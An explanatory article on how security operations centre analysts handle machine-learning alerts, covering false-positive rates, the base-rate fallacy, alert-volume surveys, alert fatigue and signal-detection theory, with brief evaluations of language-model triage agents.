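# How security operators respond to machine-learning alerts: overload, understanding, trust and display design

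## What happens between a machine's detection and an operator's decision?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, examines alerts from its detection software, and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for this work. Some organisations staff their own SOC, and others pay a provider that monitors many customers.

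Software does most of the detecting because no team could read every log entry, but people still make most of the decisions. An alert is a message sent to an operator when a detector flags an event as possibly hostile. "Operator" here means anyone who handles security alerts, including airport baggage screeners. Operators in a security operations center (SOC) are called analysts.

### One alert, from log entry to response

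The following alert is invented, but each step in its path is ordinary. At 02:13 on a Tuesday, an account named svc-backup launches a script on a company's file server. Svc-backup is a service account, which programs normally use instead of people, and it backs up files every night. The script's text is encoded, so nobody can read it at a glance. Attackers encode scripts to hide what the scripts do, but administrators' tools also encode them to keep quotation marks and line breaks from garbling a command on its way to another machine.

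The server writes a log entry with the time, the account, the program that started the script and the full command. Monitoring software passes the entry to a detector, here a machine-learning model, which scores it 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has set its threshold at 0.80, so the score produces an alert.

The alert then reaches the SIEM (security information and event management system), the console that collects alerts and logs from across the organisation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found a similar chain across them. The SIEM receives input from security tools, system logs and background data such as vulnerability scan results, and its rules combine these signals into something for an analyst to judge. One public-sector team had no SIEM, so its analysts had to go to each tool's logs directly,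 which slowed them down.

The svc-backup alert waits in a queue until a first-tier analyst, usually a junior member of the team, opens it. She first triages it, deciding whether to close it, investigate it or pass it on. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) sort the information analysts use at this point into four kinds in *'Give Me Structure'*. The analyst checks relevance, which is whether the SOC watches this server and whether the suspected attack could affect it. She looks for additional alerts, such as earlier ones from svc-backup or others from the same hour. She needs context, above all whether this account normally runs scripts at night. She also looks for evidence of the attack itself, in this case by decoding the script and finding out whether it did anything.

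Much of this is missing from the alert. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desks could not explain. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. The American standards institute NIST, in its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recommends automatically updated inventories of hardware and software, partly because they help responders judge what an incident could affect and what to deal with first.

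Most SOCs also give analysts playbooks, which are written procedures for common types of alert. According to Kersten and colleagues, these go out of date or stay too generic, and analysts fall back on habit. In their experiment with ten first-tier analysts at a commercial SOC, those who followed a structured four-stage process were 2.5 times more likely to assess an alert accurately than those who worked in their own way. The group was small, but the experiment closely reproduced the analysts' own working environment.

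If the analyst finds no scheduled job that explains the script, she escalates the alert to the second tier, which investigates incidents. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe this division of labour, in which a third tier does forensics and hunts for attacks that no detector has flagged. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, note that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack that she dismisses can continue undetected. A needless escalation wastes a colleague's time, but the colleague can still correct it. Researchers usually model triage as a choice between closing an alert and escalating it. Real teams also postpone an investigation or escalate only part of it, options that *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment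 for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) acknowledges leaving out of its simulation.

If the second tier confirms an attack, response begins. Analysts might cut the server off from the network, disable svc-backup and search other machines for the same script. An outsourced SOC often lacks the authority to do any of that and can only notify its customer.

The sequence can be untidy, as it was in a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* At 03:42 the attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the server. The attacker then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off more than a thousand alerts, 1,069 of them for a single kind of login attempt. Analysts blocked the server,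 confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related machines. They were still restoring a copy of the server for forensics on 23 December. In the centre's records of successful attacks, Yang and colleagues found that staff detected 66% on the same day, and that the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

### What the operator can see of the detector's grounds

The 0.87 came from a trained classifier. Two other common kinds of detector could have flagged the same event, and each would have given the analyst different information.

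A signature rule is a condition written by a person, such as "raise an alert when a service account launches an encoded script between 22:00 and 06:00". If the SOC can open the rule, the analyst can compare it with the log entry to see exactly why it fired and how crude it is. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold a "drop table", which the interviewee assumed was a fold-down table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

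An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags departures from it, without any description of an attack. It might flag svc-backup because the account has never launched an encoded script before. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares two such methods, and a third that learns from rewards, on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already labelled. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if it ends up alone after only a few splits. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild harmless alerts, and it treats an alert it rebuilds poorly as unlike the harmless ones. Both methods were used to sort existing alerts in this comparison, but they also work on raw log entries. The three methods prioritized largely different groups of alerts. An analyst who sees only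 the word "anomaly" therefore learns little, because what counts as unusual depends on the method and the features, and an unusual event may be harmless.

A trained classifier learns from past events that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, and gives each new event a score, such as 0.87. The model weighs many features together to produce the score, but an operator can't tell from the number how it weighed them. Developers can attach an explanation, such as a list of the features that counted most, but many alerts arrive without one. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) contrast a signature alert, which can name a particular vulnerability, with the machine-learning alert they invented for their experiment, which contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour".

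A black-box detector is one whose reasons for raising an alert the operator cannot inspect. Detectors that don't use machine learning can also be black boxes. The complaints Alahmadi and colleagues collected were mostly about commercial intrusion-detection tools whose makers keep the rules secret, and only two of the 20 people in their survey used machine-learning tools.

A single-verdict system shows one label or score, such as the bare 0.87, without alternatives or the evidence for and against it. If the screen also offered "changed backup job" and "stolen password" as possible explanations, with the log entries that support each, the system would no longer be single-verdict, even if its model stayed closed. A system that uses a readable rule is still single-verdict if its screen shows only "malicious".

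### Where language models come in

Triage was being automated before language models were used for it. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past decisions, automatically closing harmless alerts and escalating critical ones. With such a filter, the analyst might never see the svc-backup alert. *CORTEX* also warns that purely statistical models like this one can fail on new patterns and need a large, well-kept history of decisions.

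Ndichu and colleagues, who reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening, report that language models now appear at every stage after detection. One modest use is as an assistant, where the analyst pastes in a decoded script and asks what it does. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts used language models mainly to understand material and rarely to make the triage decision.

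Agents go further and investigate the alert themselves. In the workflow that Eilertsen and colleagues built, one language-model step plans searches of the logs, another summarises the results, and a third classifies the alert as malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of another round. The workflow was significantly more accurate than the same model without it, though the test covered only two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server. One clear weakness is that the third step receives only the summary, so a log entry that the summary leaves out cannot affect the decision.

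Tsegai and colleagues ran a larger test, with 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. Five common ways of organising an agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack-related alerts. Empty searches caused many of these misses. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. For example, an agent might search the wrong log for svc-backup's network connections, find none and close the case.

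In their own system, AIDA, one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them, with stronger evidence required to close an alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. That is a large improvement over the other five on the same alerts, but most of the attacks were easy to separate from harmless activity, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that no harmless alert in the sample had triggered. Escalating everything from those two rules and closing the rest unread would have missed only five attack alerts (2.2%), with no needless escalations. Only two alerts concerned an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, so the test has little bearing on a case like svc-backup.

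### Right and wrong alerts

The alert is a true positive if an intruder has stolen svc-backup's password and launched the script, and a false positive if no attack took place.

Many false positives in this broad sense are benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches its rule but the activity is legitimate. Suppose the company updated its backup software on Monday and the new version encodes its scripts. A rule against encoded scripts from service accounts then worked as its author intended. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that calling this a false positive blames the tool when only knowledge of the organisation could have shown that the activity was legitimate. Yang and colleagues distinguish benign triggers from false positives, and successful attacks from failed attempts. The distinction between benign triggers and false positives is harder to apply to a classifier, which has no written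 condition for the event to match. Whether the 0.87 was a mistake or a correct response to something that looks like an attack depends partly on what the developers trained the classifier to find.

A false negative is an attack that the detector or the operator judged harmless. The intruder's script might have scored 0.62 and produced no alert, or it might have scored 0.87 and produced an alert that a tired analyst closed as "probably the backup". Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with the supercomputing centre's alert logs and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the attacks.

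Three measures describe a detector's record over many events. Suppose it scores 200,000 script launches in a month, ten of which belong to attacks. It raises 400 alerts, eight of which concern attacks.

- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 8 of 400, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of attacks that are caught: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The base rate is the share of all examined events that are attacks: 10 of 200,000, or one in 20,000. A base rate this low tends to keep precision low even for a good detector.

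The analyst should also be careful with the score. All 400 alerts scored at least 0.80, but only 2% were attacks, so a score of 0.87 at this company cannot mean an 87% chance of an attack.

### Awareness, trust and reliance

How well the analyst decides depends on her situation awareness as well as on the detector. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The analyst perceives that the script ran at 02:13 and that the server contacted an unfamiliar address soon afterwards. She understands that someone may be controlling the server through the backup account. She anticipates that an intruder may copy out files next, because this account can read nearly all of them. She could reach the first level but not the second, for example if she noticed both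 events without connecting them.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output, and an operator can have one without the other. An analyst who distrusts the model may still escalate every alert scored above 0.85 because her playbook requires it, and another may trust the model but still decode each flagged script herself. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot measure how much people rely on a detector.

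Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated verdict instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can lead the analyst to disable svc-backup because a score of 0.87 looks high, without checking the backup schedule, or to overlook an intrusion because no alert appeared. Agreeing with the model is not enough to show automation bias, because an analyst who decodes the script, finds an attack and then agrees with the score has done her own search.

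### Why baggage screeners are a useful comparison

Airport baggage screeners make a similar decision under conditions that researchers can control more easily. A screener looks at an X-ray image and either clears the bag or rejects it. Real threats are very rare, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this rarity lowers detection because it shifts how screeners tend to respond. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* examines systems in which software flags possible explosives in the image, much as a detector flags an event. At peak hours a screener may have only a few seconds for each bag, according to *A Contraband Detection Scheme in X-ray Security Images*. After a flag, a screener has most of the evidence in one picture and can send a doubtful bag to be opened, while the svc-backup analyst has to assemble her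 evidence from several logs and may never learn whether she was right. Many airports also project fictional weapons and bombs into the images of real bags, which makes threats less rare and gives screeners regular feedback. Findings about screeners are therefore a better guide to how SOC analysts notice and accept automated flags than to how they investigate them.

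## How many alerts do security operators receive, and how many are false?

Only 2% of the alerts in the svc-backup example concerned attacks. Even a good detector can have a percentage this low when attacks are rare among the events it checks.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered an imaginary network with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, so 20 of the million entries are related to attacks.

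Now suppose a detector catches 99% of the attack entries and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 true alerts (99% of 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,980). Precision is about 20 in 1,020, or 2%. In general:

precision = (recall × attacks) ÷ (recall × attacks + false-positive rate × harmless events)

The false-positive rate in this formula is the share of harmless events that set off an alert. It is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, which is 98% here. A vendor could accurately advertise a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a detector whose alerts are 98% false.

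The next table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the detector can flag only one in every 50,000 harmless entries. Catching every attack entry while still flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. Recall can't go above 100%, while the false-positive rate can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand, so the false-positive rate largely determines what share of an analyst's alerts are real. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors built on written rules could reach a false-positive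 rate of 0.001% and still catch at least half of the attacks.

The fallacy in both titles is the common habit of ignoring the base rate in such a judgement. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which he admits surprised him too.

Two SOCs with the same detector and the same traffic can also report very different alert volumes if they count alerts in different units. Axelsson grouped the ten log entries of an intrusion into one "event", which reduced the million entries to 100,000 events and the 1,000 false alerts to 100. Precision stays at 2%, but the analyst has a tenth as many alerts to open.

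Axelsson's inputs were partly guesses. He took the figure of ten log entries per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave, but he chose two intrusions a day because he thought it reasonable for a small network. He also assumed that operators would tolerate at most one false alert in two. He based this on research in power stations and factories because nobody had run the experiment with security staff. The formula holds whatever the inputs are, but precision in a real SOC, which could be 2%, 20% or far below either, can only be measured from logs. Erbacher (2022) returned to Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called on researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true ones.

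### What one SOC's logs contain

The most detailed public count comes from the Illinois supercomputing centre that was broken into in November 2021. Yang and colleagues obtained 115,617,526 alerts that the centre's network-monitoring tool raised on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022.

The tool raised an average of 134,738 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,965 a day from December 2020. By then the centre had better rules and a router that automatically blocks the addresses behind certain alerts. The earlier average also includes alerts from heavy scanning in early 2018 by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The router handled 44.9% of the alerts in the second period, which left a team of nine with 13,764 a day, or about one every six seconds around the clock. The team could not have investigated alerts at that pace, so they presumably closed most of them in bulk or left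 them alone.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause. They identified failed attack attempts from the router's record of blocked addresses, after removing the harmless ones. To count benign triggers, they went through every alert category with two of the centre's analysts and included only clear cases.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
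| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

How many of these alerts were false depends on what counts as an attack. About one alert in 13,000 was real if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% were if failed attempts count too. In the second case, between 49% and 73% of alerts were false positives in the broad sense that includes benign triggers, depending on what the unknown quarter contains. It is impossible to tell from the logs how many alerts were false in the narrowest sense, where a rule fires on something it was never meant to match. Any such alerts are among the unknowns, along with more failed attempts, more benign triggers and possibly attacks that the centre missed.

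Even one in 13,000 overstates how often an analyst sees a sign of a successful attack, because the break-in of November 2021 produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in those 19 months produced the remaining 13.

Failed attempts are hard to categorise. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, whereas failed attempts at the Illinois centre set off about 6,800 alerts a day. The centre's network is far bigger than his imaginary one, but the difference also shows that attacks are not rare if every automated scan from the internet counts as one. Most failed attempts need no human attention, but some might deserve it. The intruder of November 2021 had scanned the centre on five separate days about a month earlier. The tool raised an alert on each of those days, but nobody had a reason to pick those five out of the thousands around them.

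Yang and colleagues attribute 38% of the benign triggers to security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 38% were notices unrelated to attacks, mostly about failures in the monitoring tool's own logging. About a fifth involved the system that translates website names into addresses, largely because the centre hosts websites for outside partners and its rules treat an outside name on an inside machine as a sign of a break-in. A SOC can predict much of this activity if someone tells it what to expect, but that did not always happen. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking router and had not documented.

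The centre sometimes found an attack even when few of the alerts were real. When somebody misused an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, the monitoring tool raised one relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, and the centre discovered the misuse from that alert. It had written the rule that triggered the alert after missing an earlier case of the same kind. Yang and colleagues also found that successful attacks tended to produce rare combinations of alerts, though they had data on only three such attacks.

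These records come from one research centre with an unusually open network, where outside researchers log in all the time and strangers can reach many of the machines. A bank with a strict firewall would presumably see fewer failed attempts. The alerts come from one tool, so the SOC's real total was higher. The mix of causes may differ at other SOCs, but it is probably also hard to determine there, since two analysts who knew this network well could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts.

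### Why analysts call most alerts false

Few SOCs give researchers access to their logs, so most of what is known about false alerts comes from asking people. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online and used the answers to plan interviews of about an hour each with 21. The interviews covered seven SOCs, five in the United Kingdom, one in Bulgaria and one in India. Five of the seven were outsourced providers. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, asking senior staff to pass on the invitation, and stopped when the last interviews brought up no new themes.

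In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. They were more evenly split on whether those systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, with six saying yes and seven no. Nine respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some in large enterprises received more than 100,000. One respondent judged one in every 100 investigated alerts to be a real threat, and another judged 50 in every 200 to be legitimate.

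The 99% in the paper's title is one person's estimate. A lead analyst at an outsourced provider told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives," and added that the team still had to look at them.

Interviewees defined "false positive" in different ways. An incident responder at another provider said most alerts are "benign triggers". A manager described a rule that flags outdated versions of Java. The rule is always right, but it floods the SOC with alerts because so many companies run outdated Java. A third interviewee said an alert is recorded as false if the customer already knows about the activity. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% are benign triggers.

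That conclusion rests on the impressions of a few interviewees, since nobody in the study sorted a sample of alerts. The Illinois logs partly support it. Benign triggers were the largest group there, but Yang and colleagues could confirm only a 49% share, and much of that was notices about failed logging.

The interviewees also gave reasons for false alerts that have little to do with a detector's accuracy. Rule writers keep rules loose so that each one catches many variants of an attack, and then have no time to tighten them. Analysts at outsourced SOCs pass doubtful alerts on to customers because they fear looking incompetent or incurring contractual fines.

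Alahmadi and colleagues used the complaints to derive five qualities that an alert should have, with machine-learning tools especially in mind: reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Reliable alerts are not based on clues that attackers change often, such as domain names, or clues that are too broad, such as a version of Java. Explainable alerts include the reason they fired, which many commercial tools reduce to a single generic sentence. Analytical systems help analysts answer the questions they would ask anyway, such as whether the activity is still going on. Contextual alerts take account of the customer's business as well as its network. One team had been misled by a customer's silence on a Friday, which was outside that customer's working week. Transferable detectors adapt to each organisation, because the same activity can be routine in one and alarming in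 another.

All five are reasonable responses to what the interviewees said, but the researchers did not build alerts with these qualities and test whether analysts made better decisions.

### Interviewees who did not mind false positives

Earlier interviews seem to contradict all this. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, including airlines, finance and education. They write in the introduction that none of the 18 considered false positives a major issue, but in their detailed results only 15 people said this, while one analyst and two managers complained of a high rate.

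Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether false positives were frequent, while Kokulu and colleagues asked whether they were a problem. False positives can be frequent without being a problem if a team has a routine for dealing with them. Everyone Kokulu and colleagues interviewed adjusted the rules by hand as they came across false alerts. One manager was satisfied with his team's cycle for doing this. Another warned that he could get rid of every false positive if asked, but would then miss some real attacks.

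Differences between the samples also matter for this routine. Thirteen of the 18 people in the 2019 study worked in in-house SOCs, where an analyst can ask colleagues in person what a server is for. Most of the SOCs in the later study were outsourced and depended on the information each customer chose to share. More than half of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees were managers, who may not routinely close alerts themselves.

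Definitions probably explain some of the rest. Alahmadi and colleagues, who took up the question because of the 2019 result, distinguish false alerts from those that are correct but useless. This distinction could explain the result, because an analyst who considers an outdated-Java alert correct but useless can have a queue full of such alerts and still say that false positives are not a big problem.

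The 2019 interviewees complained most about poor visibility of the network. About 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers said they lacked a full picture of which devices were on it and how they were connected. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) contrasts the two studies, placing Kokulu and colleagues among those who think SOCs detect too little and Alahmadi and colleagues among those who think rules are not specific enough. The studies conflict less than this suggests, because Kokulu and colleagues list low visibility among the common causes of false positives, and missing knowledge of the network also makes a benign trigger hard to recognise. The two groups of interviewees may well have been describing the same problem, with the 2019 group identifying its cause and the other its result.

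In a 2025 survey on detection and response, which the security company Rapid7 distributes, false positives are still among the barriers that teams struggle with, along with limited budgets and a shortage of skilled staff.

### The vendor surveys

Companies that sell security products publish surveys with far larger samples. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat-detection software, surveyed 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and other decision-makers, and Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* gives the main figures. Crogl, which makes an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned a survey from the Ponemon Institute, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) gives the Ponemon survey's sample as 649.

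Prophet Security, another company that sells AI for SOCs, has run two surveys. Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* covers the first, which had 282 respondents, and AppSec Adventures' *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025) appears to cover the same one. The second had 250 respondents, and its figures come from the company's own summary, Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), and from Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026).

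| Survey | Alerts a day | Alerts left | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 2,992 (average) | 63% "unaddressed" | Techzine |
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | over 4,300 (average) | 63% not investigated | BriefGlance |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 960 (average) | 40% never investigated | AppSec Adventures, Channel Insider |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | about 100 (median) | 28% not investigated, for lack of time or staff | Kohgadai, Expert Insights |

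The daily volumes differ by a factor of more than 40, partly because some are medians and others are averages. A few very large organisations can pull an average far above the median. If nine organisations receive 100 alerts a day and a tenth receives 8,700, the median is 100 and the average is 960. Prophet Security's two figures are therefore not evidence that alert volumes fell by 90% in a year. The mix of company sizes in a sample can also change the average a great deal. In Prophet Security's 2025 survey, firms with 20,000 or more employees reported over 3,000 alerts a day, while smaller firms reported about 500.

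People also mean different things by "alert". The experts who helped Alahmadi and colleagues prepare their survey used "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what the SIEM produces after combining several alerts. Totals also depend on what is counted. The Illinois centre could correctly report either 24,965 alerts a day from its monitoring tool or 13,764 after automatic blocking. The tool also groups a scan of many machines into one alert, and when Yang and colleagues counted one alert per target instead, the total rose to about 85,600 a day.

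"Unaddressed" and "not investigated" are just as loosely defined. An alert that the Illinois router handled by blocking the sender was not investigated, but it was dealt with. An analyst who closes 200 identical Java alerts with one click may or may not count them as investigated. It is also unclear whether alerts closed by an AI system count, and 79% of SOCs use AI tools, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*.

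A rough calculation suggests that the surveys counted different things. If Vectra AI's average organisation leaves 63% of its 2,992 daily alerts unaddressed, it deals with about 1,100 a day. The typical organisation in Prophet Security's 2026 survey deals with about 70. Techzine also reports that Vectra AI's respondents spend an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage. To deal with 1,100 alerts in that time, one person would have to clear one every eight seconds. Either several people each spend 2.5 hours, or most of the 1,100 are looked at only briefly.

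All of these figures are people's estimates, and no survey company inspected any logs. Vectra AI's 63% seems to come from subtracting the share of alerts that respondents think they can handle from 100%. Kimbrel (2026), writing for the company in *Why Cyber Resilience is Lagging in the AI Era*, says that respondents can deal with just over a third of their alerts, and Techzine gives that share as 36%. People who feel overworked may well guess low when asked how much they can handle. The 63% in the Ponemon survey is also what remains after subtracting the share that teams investigate, so the match between the two figures is weaker confirmation than it looks.

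Many of the people who answer such surveys do not triage alerts. In another vendor survey, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, only 8% of the 1,540 participants were security operators, analysts or incident responders. Far more were executives, directors or managers, who may know the figure in a monthly report but not what an analyst did with each alert. People who feel strongly about alert overload may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, though the published figures do not show how large this effect is.

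In Prophet Security's 2026 survey, 60 per cent of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. This is the share who remember it happening at least once, so it can be high even if only one ignored alert in a million matters. The answers also depend on hindsight, since an alert looks much more significant once people know that an attack followed.

Finally, every sponsor in the table sells a product that promises to reduce the backlog, so a big backlog is good for sales. That doesn't make the answers false, and Vectra AI did publish a fall in daily alerts, from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. But sponsors choose the questions and which answer goes into the headline. Vectra AI's respondents were also suspicious of the industry, with 59% feeling that vendors flood them with meaningless alerts to avoid responsibility if a breach occurs.

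## Why do operators respond less when most alerts are false?

An analyst who has closed forty alerts about harmless backups will probably expect the next alert to be a false alarm too. People in the industry call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least four processes that need different remedies.

### Four ways to miss a real alert

The best-known explanation is the cry-wolf effect. The Swiss security research centre CASRA traces the idea to work by Breznitz in 1983, and its *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) explains that operators ignore alerts if they have experienced many false ones. Because operators learn this disbelief from experience, it should build up gradually, and an analyst new to the team should not have it yet. It should affect both true and false alerts, and apply mainly to the detector that produced the false ones.

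In probability matching, an operator who believes that a quarter of alerts are true responds to about a quarter of them, even without a history of false alerts. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students computer tasks and interrupted them with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alerts they expected, while the rest responded to all alerts or none. More urgent alerts and harder main tasks also changed the response rate modestly.

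Matching is a poor strategy if the alerts all look alike. When 75% are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who responds to every alert is right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who responds to a random 75% of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive during a long watch. If it declines, an operator does worse later in a session, however accurate the detector is, and a break should help. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023) describes a trial in which security officers inspected images for up to an hour. The results suggest that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration wanes. Sawyer's *Cyber Vigilance* links poorer performance in cyber defence to two factors besides time, rarer attacks and a faster stream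 of events. The people affected also reported a high mental workload.

Finally, people tend to overlook rare targets even when no detector is involved, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested it with a simulated office job in which each participant handled 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by roughly the same amount. With only three attacks per person at the lowest rate, individual scores are very coarse, so the result depends on the group average.

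As an automated filter removes more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people are more likely to miss them. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox".

These processes are hard to tell apart in a SOC because an analyst looks mostly at alerts, so the share of attacks among the items she examines is roughly the detector's precision. For a baggage screener, who looks at every bag, the share of bags with a threat is separate from the precision of the software's alerts. If the detector's precision falls, disbelief, matching and the prevalence effect all predict that the analyst will respond less. Only declining vigilance has an obvious sign of its own, which is a difference in how she responds between the start and the end of a shift.

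### Ability and willingness

Signal-detection theory distinguishes between an operator's ability to tell attacks from harmless events and her willingness to respond. It assumes that each alert gives her an impression of how suspicious it is. Her impressions of harmless events form one bell curve, and her impressions of attacks form another that overlaps the first but is centered higher on the scale of suspicion.

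Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from two shares:

d′ = z(share of attacks escalated) − z(share of harmless alerts escalated)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The response criterion, beta (β), describes the point on the scale above which the analyst escalates. If attacks and harmless events were equally common, an impression of exactly that strength would be β times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless event. An analyst with a β above 1 is reluctant to escalate, and one with a β below 1 is quick to do so.

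An analyst with a d′ of 2 and a β of 1 escalates 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless alerts. If a month of mostly false alerts makes her more reluctant to escalate and her β rises to 7.4, she escalates 50% of attacks and 2% of harmless alerts. She can still tell attacks from harmless alerts as well as before, so more training in recognising attacks would not address the cause of the extra misses.

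A higher β is not necessarily a mistake, however. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, note that the best criterion depends on how probable a real event is, what errors cost and what correct responses are worth. The standard formula is:

best β = (harmless share ÷ attack share) × (value of a correct dismissal + cost of a needless response) ÷ (value of a caught attack + cost of a missed one)

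The first ratio rises as precision falls, from 1 when half of the alerts are real to 49 when 2% are. If nothing else changes, an operator should respond less when more alerts are false.

### When it is rational to ignore a class of alerts

Suppose that checking an alert takes $20 of an analyst's time and always reveals an attack if there is one, and that a missed attack costs $50,000 more than a caught one. The company receives two classes of alert. Two percent of the alerts for encoded scripts are attacks, as in the svc-backup example, and one in 10,000 of the alerts for outdated versions of Java is an attack. These figures are invented.

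| | Encoded script | Outdated Java |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are attacks | 2% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss from ignoring one alert | $1,000 | $5 |
| Cost of checking one alert | $20 | $20 |
| Best β | 0.02 | 4 |
| Chance that 50 alerts in a row are all harmless | 36% | 99.5% |

Ignoring the Java alerts is rational, because each check costs $20 and prevents an expected loss of $5. Ignoring the script alerts would be a serious mistake, even though 98% of them are harmless. Checking breaks even when one alert in 2,500 is an attack, so a class of alerts can be 99.9% false and still be worth checking.

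The best β leads to the same conclusion for an analyst who has already glanced at the alert. She should act on a Java alert only if what she sees is at least four times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity, but she should escalate a script alert unless what she sees favours an innocent explanation by about 50 to 1.

An analyst's own experience is a bad guide to which class of alert is safe to ignore, because the two classes can feel identical. More than a third of analysts who open 50 script alerts will see no attacks, and nearly everyone who opens 50 Java alerts will also see none. The team therefore needs to count outcomes over thousands of alerts. Even then, their count of attacks will be too low if analysts have closed some real attacks as harmless.

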